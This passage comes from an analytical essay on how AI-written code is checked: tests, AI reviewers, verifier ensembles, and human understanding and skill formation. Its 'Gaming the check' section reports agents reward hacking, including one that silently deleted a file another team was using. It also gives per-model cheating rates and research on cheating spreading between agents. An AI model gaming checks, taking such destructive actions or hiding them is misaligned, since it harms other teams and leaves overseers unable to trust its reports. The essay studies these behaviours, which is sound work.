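However, these agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR doesn't rule out that the models could have passed review with better instructions. Models have also improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Merge scores rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is barely significant and mostly disappears if you count only the best models of their time. So METR's studies are strong evidence that passing tests overstated how useful AI code was in 2025, but they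 provide little evidence about how long that will last.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, and these tests can reject a different fix that works just as well. For one of the 27 issues METR's maintainers looked at, they would have merged a change that failed the tests. A false rejection does less harm than a bug, but it may lead an agent to spend hours rewriting correct code.

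### AI reviewers in use

An AI reviewer can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for. Most published figures on how well this works come from the companies that make the reviewers.

Anthropic built an automated code reviewer after its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and review had become a bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16% before the tool was introduced to 54% now. The reviewer finds issues in 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those that change fewer than 50.

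In one case, it found a problem in a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. As with the sales-tax change, the diff was short and easy to approve too quickly.

At $20 a review, the tool pays for itself if a review saves at least 12 minutes of a colleague's time at $100 an hour, or if one review in 50 prevents a $1,000 error.

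OpenAI built its own reviewer for much the same reason, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). ZenML's summary, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex*, reports that the reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day and that, within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) said that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive and that the reviewer did significantly better when it could see the whole repository, not just the diff.

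OpenAI designed its reviewer to favor precision over recall. Precision is the share of its comments that are right, and recall is the share of all errors that it finds. Suppose a day's changes contain 20 errors and the reviewer makes 12 comments, ten of which point to real errors. Its precision is 83%, which developers will like, but its recall is 50%, so ten errors get through. A team needs to know the recall, which is d in the delegation formula, to decide whether people can stop reading. The figures from both companies cover the comments the reviewers made but not the errors they missed.

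Even precision is hard to estimate from these figures. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored some wrong comments without marking them. At OpenAI, 47.3% of comments led to no change, but some of those may have been correct and too minor to act on. The two tools could therefore have similar false-alarm rates despite the different numbers.

False alarms matter because they take up the time that an AI reviewer is supposed to save. Vaughan (2026), in *OpenCodeReview and the Determinism Dividend*, cites industry measurements in which under 30% of the output of unconstrained AI reviewers was useful. If three comments in ten are useful and each of the others takes three minutes to dismiss, a developer spends seven minutes on false alarms for every useful comment. Vaughan says developers soon learn to ignore such a reviewer, and then it no longer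 matters how many real bugs it can find. He blames the software around the model rather than the model.

The developers of the OpenHands coding agent tried to compare their review bot directly with human reviewers. A language model lists the suggestions that the bot and the reviewers made on each pull request, then determines which ones made it into the merged code (OpenHands, *The Verification Stack*, 2026). This is better than counting reactions, but it misses errors that neither the bot nor the reviewers noticed. OpenHands also reports that the mean time to merge fell by 58% after it introduced the bot. There was no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the drop was due to the bot, and faster merging doesn't show that fewer errors got through.

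A convincing independent test would use real pull requests with known errors, either planted or discovered months later, and measure how many each AI and human reviewer finds. It would also need changes without errors, to measure false alarms.

### Picking out the right answer

At OpenAI, the same Codex model writes the code and reviews it. Whether this is a problem depends on how often the model makes the same mistake in both roles, which machine-learning researchers have studied under the name "generation-verification gap".

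The name suggests Karpathy's argument, but the gap has nothing to do with how long people take. A model answers the same question many times, and a second program, called a verifier, picks one of the answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as:

gap = Pass@K − success rate

Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is right, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a right one. Suppose a model gives 20 answers to each of 100 maths questions. Its first answer is right for 60 questions, and at least one of its 20 answers is right for 90. If the verifier picks a right answer for 75, the success rate is 15 percentage points higher than with the first answer alone, but 15 points below Pass@20. That gap is the 15 questions for which the model produced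 a right answer but the verifier picked a wrong one, which never happens with a proof checker.

Other verifiers are weaker. One might accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Given ten candidate answers to a question, two of them right, it would accept on average 1.6 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones, so only 40% of the answers it accepts would be right.

Combining verifiers can help a lot. If three verifiers of this quality make unrelated mistakes, all three accept a right answer 51% of the time but a wrong one only 2.7% of the time. Of the answers all three accept, 83% are right.

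Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines up to 33 verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. The verifiers are language models prompted to act as judges and "reward models" trained to score answers. It is hard to tell which verifiers are accurate without an answer key, so Weaver estimates this mainly from how often they agree with each other.

For example, suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Assume that they make independent mistakes, that each is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, and that all are better than guessing. Then the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. If right and wrong answers are equally common, A's vote should outweigh B's and C's combined, whereas a simple majority would let B and C overrule A.

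The verifiers also use different scoring scales, and some are not good enough to include. Weaver converts the scores to yes-or-no votes, discards the worst verifiers, and uses known answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are correct.

This worked well on maths and reasoning questions. With answers generated by Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly cheap model, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, about the same as OpenAI's more advanced o3-mini. Generating and checking many answers takes a lot of computing power, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined verdict. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

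The weak point is the assumption that the verifiers make independent mistakes. In the earlier example, three verifiers each accept 30% of wrong answers. If half of those acceptances have a common cause, all three verifiers accept the same 15% of wrong answers for that reason. Only 45% of the answers that all three accept are then right, hardly better than the 40% with one verifier. Adding more verifiers with the same weakness wouldn't help. Shared mistakes also distort Weaver's accuracy estimates, because two verifiers that make the same errors often agree and therefore look reliable.

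Martin has different models review the same code, which is a sensible response to this. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and Martin notes that they can all agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

Code may also be easier to check than other work. As Willison says, you can usually tell whether a program works, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI has done a good job on an essay or a lawsuit. In the TASTE test, models choosing between research proposals did little better than guessing. Combining such models won't help much, because a model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions adds no information.

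### Gaming the check

A wrong draft can pass an imperfect check by luck, and repeated attempts make this more likely. If 5% of an agent's wrong drafts pass the tests, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong drafts passes is 64%. An automatic cycle of writing, checking and fixing therefore needs a final check that the agent hasn't used during the cycle, such as Martin trying the finished program.

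A more serious problem is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check without doing the job. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only the free space would have counted this as a success.

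| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may or may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

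How far a team can trust a passed check therefore depends heavily on the model. If a team merged 13 changes a day and its agents cheated as often as in these scenarios, a model with a 0.8% cheating rate would cheat about once every two working weeks, one at 8.0% about once a day, and one at 62.8% about eight times a day. Real rates may well be lower, since many ordinary tasks may not offer a shortcut. The low scores also show that a very capable model can be checked automatically and still cheat rarely.

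Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

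An AI reviewer offered only limited protection. In one experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid's results make shared errors a greater concern for large teams of agents. If 20 agents work separately and one cheats, the other 19 solutions are still useful for comparison. If they all read the same record, one cheat can turn up in most of the solutions, and their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right. Rejecting a cheat protects the program from that one change, but the team may also have to hide the cheat from the other agents.

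Somebody also has to look for cheating that the checks missed. When NIST, the US standards institute, used an automatic tool to search old test records for cheating, people confirmed each successful case the tool found. This removed false alarms, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases.

### The work left for people

Each kind of checker leaves people with different work:

| Checker | What it can find out | What people still do |
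|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Whether the program gives the expected results in the cases tested | Decide what to expect, think of missing cases, notice tests that are too strict |
| AI reviewer | Whether a change contains likely bugs, including untested ones | Judge its comments, measure what it misses, approve the change |
| Combined verifiers | Which of several answers is most likely right | Supply some known answers, look for shared mistakes |
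| Proof checker | Whether a proof is valid | Confirm that the theorem is the intended one |
| Monitoring | Whether a running program shows signs of failure | Decide what counts as failure, make up for harm already done |

Much of this is specification, or deciding what the program should do. People can't do all of it in advance. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Jain argued that a specification can't contain decisions nobody has made yet. The shop owner in the sales-tax example may not have thought about refunds until a reviewer asks. An AI reviewer can ask too, and may do so more reliably than a tired colleague, but somebody at the shop still has to decide how the program should handle refunds.

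Making code easier to generate can add to the work of checking it. Willison now often has agents build three prototypes of a feature instead of one, but he isn't confident about how to tell which is best. All three may work perfectly. He expects to need ordinary usability testing to find out which one users prefer, and an agent can't speed that up much if the users are people.

Auditing the checker takes far less time than reading everything. A team that merges 13 changes a day merges about 2,800 a year. Reading them all at half an hour each takes 1,400 hours, while reading a random 5% takes 70. If a careful reader finds nothing wrong in those 140 changes, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than about 2% of its merged changes contain errors. That may be good enough for an internal dashboard but not for a payment system, where the team might read every change, in line with Osmani's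 sorting by blast radius.

This kind of audit also has to continue, because a checker that caught 90% of an old model's errors might catch only half of a new model's.

Responsibility can't be divided in the same way. Anthropic's AI reviewer doesn't approve changes, and according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, its findings don't block them either. A person decides, and the company bears the loss if the decision is wrong. The decision needn't take long, since the person can rely on the tests and the AI's findings for most changes. But Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the AI reviewer too much. If they approve every change it doesn't comment on, their approval catches no additional errors, and the company might as well let the AI approve those changes and spend the developers' time on an audit.

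## Whether human understanding is the remaining limit

Even if machines do the routine checking, somebody still has to decide what the agents work on and take responsibility for the result. People disagree about how much understanding this takes and whether a shortage of it will limit what AI can produce.

### Karpathy's advice in March and April 2026

Karpathy told the No Priors podcast on 20 March that he had probably not typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). That month, drawing a lesson from autoresearch, he advised researchers to "remove yourself as the bottleneck". An agent sits idle while it waits for a person's next prompt. The Decoder reports that he limited this advice to areas with objective metrics, and that he thought researchers at leading AI companies trusted their own intuition too much. He wanted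 many agents to try different changes in parallel to "emulate a research community" (Fortune, 2026).

A month later, Karpathy told founders at an event that understanding was "still the bottleneck" (Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* dates the event to 20 April). He kept thinking about a tweet's claim that you can outsource your thinking but not your understanding. Information still had to get into his own brain, he said, and he was becoming the bottleneck in knowing what to build, why it was worth building and how to direct his agents.

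One of Karpathy's examples was tensors, the grids of numbers neural networks use. He no longer remembers each library's names for the commands that rearrange them, because agents handle that detail. But he still has to know that a program can either reuse the stored numbers in a new arrangement or copy them. If a tensor holds a billion two-byte numbers, a needless copy uses another two gigabytes of memory. Someone who didn't know the difference wouldn't think to ask the agent about it.

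The March and April remarks are mostly consistent because they are about different steps. In autoresearch, a person chooses the score and writes the instructions, and then has no reason to watch each run. Suppose a researcher needs four hours to understand one batch of results and choose the next goal, and the agents need 20 hours to run the batch. Approving every run would make the 20 hours longer for little benefit. But even instant agents would make the 24-hour cycle only six times faster, and after that only quicker understanding would help.

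There is still some tension between them. Researchers learn partly by watching experiments fail, so someone who stays out of the loop may understand less when choosing the next goal. Autoresearch also found improvements that Karpathy had missed, so his understanding was an imperfect guide to which changes to try. It may be a better guide to which goals to pursue, but he gave no comparable test of that.

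The meaning of "bottleneck" has also changed. In June 2025 it meant the time a person needs to read a diff, and now it means not knowing what to ask for. You can measure reading time and shorten it by hiring more reviewers, but the newer limit is harder to measure, and more staff may not help. Karpathy didn't call this limit permanent either. In April he complained that models write bloated code and can't simplify it, but he saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing that.

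### Understanding in order to take part

Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, argues in *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026) that participating in a project is a better reason to understand its code than verifying it. A project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and ideas for the next round come partly from knowing how the program works now. For example, a shop owner who knows that the program stores a tax rate with each order might realise that it could easily handle customers in other states. Many people say they need to understand code to verify it, but Litt thinks this reason is slightly wrong because verification ends in approval or rejection, and agents are getting better at checking their own work.

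Litt's first technique is the explainer, a document that an agent writes about a change it has made. In his own instructions, which he uses every day, he tells the agent to begin with background on what was there before and to explain the idea of the change before showing any code. In one example, an agent had changed the perspective of a video game set in a garden. The explainer introduces the game engine, then isometric projection (a way of drawing three-dimensional scenes on a flat screen), and lets the reader drag rocks around the garden and watch their coordinates change. The code comes last, in what Litt calls a "literate diff", which puts the changes in a sensible order with explanations in between, instead of listing the changed files alphabetically as an ordinary diff does.

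He also recommends quizzes that test whether programmers understand a change, and "micro-worlds", small simulations they can play with to see how a system behaves.

Litt says a literate diff is faster to review than a raw one, but he gives no timings. An explainer can also repeat the agent's mistake. An explainer for MenuGen's payment code would probably have said that the program matches purchases to accounts by email address. The flaw is easier to notice in that sentence than in the code, but the reader still has to realize that some customers have two addresses. If the agent wrote a quiz, the answer key would list "by email address" as correct.

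Unlike Karpathy's June 2025 argument, Litt's would hold even if machines checked code perfectly. Litt's argument would be much weaker if agents also became better than well-informed people at deciding what to build next, although some people would still want to take part.

### Understanding in order to own the result

The software engineer Alex Ewerlöf argues in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) that you can't be responsible for something you don't understand, because you have to understand a system to work out why it failed and repair it. A person has to answer for what an AI does, since a court can't fine or imprison the AI.

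Ewerlöf lists four kinds of software that people can use without reading the code: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check, and AI that someone deliberately uses to harm a target. For everything else, the time people spend understanding the code should depend on how much risk is tolerable, which is less for a bank than for a hobbyist. It should also depend on how many people use the program, whether a failure would spread to other systems, whether anything would contain it, and how soon someone would notice.

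The legal point is sound, but it doesn't require every owner to understand the code. An airline answers for its aircraft although no single employee understands every part of them. It relies on manufacturers, inspectors and insurers, and on being able to find out quickly why something broke. A company could treat AI-written code the same way if somebody, or perhaps another AI, could reliably explain a failure in time to fix it. Ewerlöf also has a low opinion of the code that models write, but the argument about ownership doesn't depend on it, because somebody has to answer for good code too.

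### Verification as the scarce input

Economists have turned the idea of a human limit into a formal model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify. They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is:

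cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, and S is how much experience the reviewer has. A company automates a task if a machine does it for less than the human wage, and can afford to verify the machine's work if verification costs less than a budget B.

The model's main quantities are shares of all tasks. The example in the last column is invented:

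| Quantity | Meaning | Out of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent measurability | Tasks that are cheaper to automate | 60 |
| Human measurability | Tasks that people can afford to verify | 50 |
| Measurability gap | The first number minus the second | 10 |
| Verifiable share | Tasks that are both | 35 |
| Unverified zone | Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify | 25 |

The measurability gap can understate the danger, and it does here. People can afford to verify 50 tasks, but machines don't yet do 15 of those cheaply, so being able to verify those 15 doesn't reduce the 25 tasks in the unverified zone.

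Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap will widen. With enough computing power, all 100 tasks become cheap to automate. If people can still afford to verify only 50, the number of unverified tasks doubles from 25 to 50. Companies will use AI for those tasks anyway, because others bear part of the loss when something goes wrong.

They also expect people's ability to verify to shrink, because juniors gain experience by doing routine work and AI is taking that work over. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at:

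S = (time on routine work + time on deliberate practice) / rate of forgetting

Suppose juniors spend 50% of their time on routine work and 10% on deliberate practice, and the rate of forgetting is 0.3. Their experience settles at 2. If automation cuts routine work to 20% of their time, experience settles at 1. With a wage of 100 and a budget of 500, a company can then afford to verify only tasks whose outcomes become clear within five days, down from ten.

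More practice would make up for this, and AI can help by simulating realistic cases. But Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can't prepare people for problems beyond the current frontier, because AI can also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Senior staff face a different problem, the "codifier's curse", in which each correction they make can become training data for the system that replaces them.

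Catalini told Murray that "the ladder is breaking," and Murray also reports that employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The drop fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that the remaining juniors learn less or that companies have become worse at checking.

The formula for verification costs measures how long somebody is liable for an undetected error, whereas Karpathy's checking time is how long they spend looking for it. That delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a bad investment. The formula fits the research agenda in the earlier table of tasks well, but it leaves out the hour a reviewer spends reading a long diff.

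The formula also depends on wages. The prediction about juniors holds the wage fixed, so less experience makes checking more expensive. But in an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience. A reviewer with four times the experience might earn eight times as much, which doubles the cost of checking. Taken literally, that version implies that less experience makes checking cheaper, unless experts become so scarce that their wages rise anyway.

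The model's weakest assumption is about AI that checks AI. In the model, the cost of this checking falls towards zero as computing power grows, which would remove the human bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues avoid that conclusion by adding a penalty for shared blind spots, which makes agents drift faster from what people want. They assume that the penalty is much greater than one but don't estimate it. Drift in their equation is proportional to the penalty times the measurability gap, so if AI checking shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size, a penalty of 3 leaves people better off than before, while a penalty of 30 leaves them worse off. The prediction that human verification stays scarce therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured and that presumably varies with the task and the choice of checkers.

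The model is also hard to refute because of how it defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer, it counts as execution. The part left for people is by definition what machines can't yet measure, so progress in automatic checking can make that part very small but can't disprove the claim that it is scarce.

### Whether people who delegate can still check

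In his January 2026 notes, Karpathy wrote that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. He thought he could still review code well, because writing it requires recalling many small details of syntax that a reader only has to recognise. That is plausible, since many people can still read a foreign language long after they can no longer speak it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about people who operate industrial plants, that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep their skills by using them, so the operator is out of practice when they have to step in. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had once run them by hand, so they still had skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

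Karpathy is like one of those first operators, so his experience can't show whether someone who has always used agents would review code as well as he does.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their failures are too rare to learn from. A reviewer who reads 16 changes a day sees about three bad ones a day if 20% are bad, but only one every six days if 1% are. Software failures are easier to recover from than failures in a chemical plant, since a programmer can often restore yesterday's version and then look for the fault without rushing.

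*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on how people learn a new tool with AI. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding what is wrong with code and why).

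Anthropic reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The score gap was largest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to what a reviewer does.

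Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
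| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers without AI and were slightly faster. People who had AI do the checking scored worst. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who had AI debug their code may have been struggling already.

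The experiment doesn't contradict what Karpathy said about himself, because he has known how to program for decades, while these engineers were learning something new. The quiz also didn't test writing code, so it didn't measure whether reading suffers less than writing. But the experiment does limit how far his claim extends, because reading skill can outlast writing skill only in people who acquired it, and the engineers who used AI acquired less of it.

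If the share of errors a reviewer catches fell in the same proportion as the quiz scores, it would drop from 90% to 67%. In the earlier example where a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, the expected time for delegating and checking would then rise from 63 minutes to about 104, slightly more than doing the task by hand. The real effect could be much smaller or larger, because nobody has measured how quiz scores relate to errors caught. A less skilled person would also take longer to do the task by hand.

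A chat assistant also leaves more of the work to the programmer than an agent does. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent submitted games as accurate as those of experts, but understood their code less well. A reviewer or an employer therefore can't assume that the author of good code understands it.

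Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent users did slightly better, because they started with better code. Among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This supports Litt, since people who understood less found it harder to take the project further. However, his argument is about people who still have an agent.

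It is less clear what the result means for checking code. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, such as which functions their code contained. The study found no such difference on questions about how the website would behave if somebody changed a piece of the code, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs to know. But with so few students, it could easily have missed one.

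Other trials also suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and people who asked for explanations gained most. Across another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

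Studies in which people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except for those linked to teams at elite competitions. That fits the missing junior loop, though the strongest learners seem to escape it.

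### Human judgment in forecasts of AI research

Any forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research has to quantify what humans contribute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, did this in a model published in December 2025. In the model, coding work and computing power together determine how many experiments a lab can run, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the lab learns from each one. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, and progress becomes harder as the easier discoveries run out. AI takes over the coding first and the judgment later.

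In a simplified example with invented numbers, coding and computing power start out equally important and combine as in Amdahl's law (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), so unlimited coding only doubles the number of experiments. If the lab also learns twice as much from each experiment, research effort rises fourfold. Until AI has better judgment than the lab's researchers, the extra learning per experiment has to come from people.

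The ceiling on experiments depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between coding work and computing power. If it is above one, more coding work can make up for a shortage of computing power without limit, perhaps because agents find ways to learn the same thing from smaller runs. Researchers have little data to estimate it from, since no lab has ever had unlimited coding work.

The formula also treats taste as a constant multiplier, however many experiments a lab runs. Karpathy's April remark suggests that the multiplier falls as experiments increase, because people need time to absorb results. Suppose a lab doubles its experiments but its researchers can think carefully about only as many as before. If the extra experiments are worth a quarter as much as the others, research effort rises by 25% instead of doubling. Researchers' limited time matters less for cheap experiments with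 a clear score, such as those in autoresearch.

Another assumption in the model is that AI's research taste improves along with its other abilities. If it does, human judgment limits progress only for a while. The TASTE results from August and November give some reason to doubt that assumption, since newer AI models were no better at choosing between safety proposals. But choosing between training experiments may be easier to learn, because the results come back sooner.

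The formula doesn't account for checking separately. If agents report an improvement that comes from a flawed test, the experiment counts like any other. The lab may find the mistake only when it tries the change on a larger model, which takes far more computing power.
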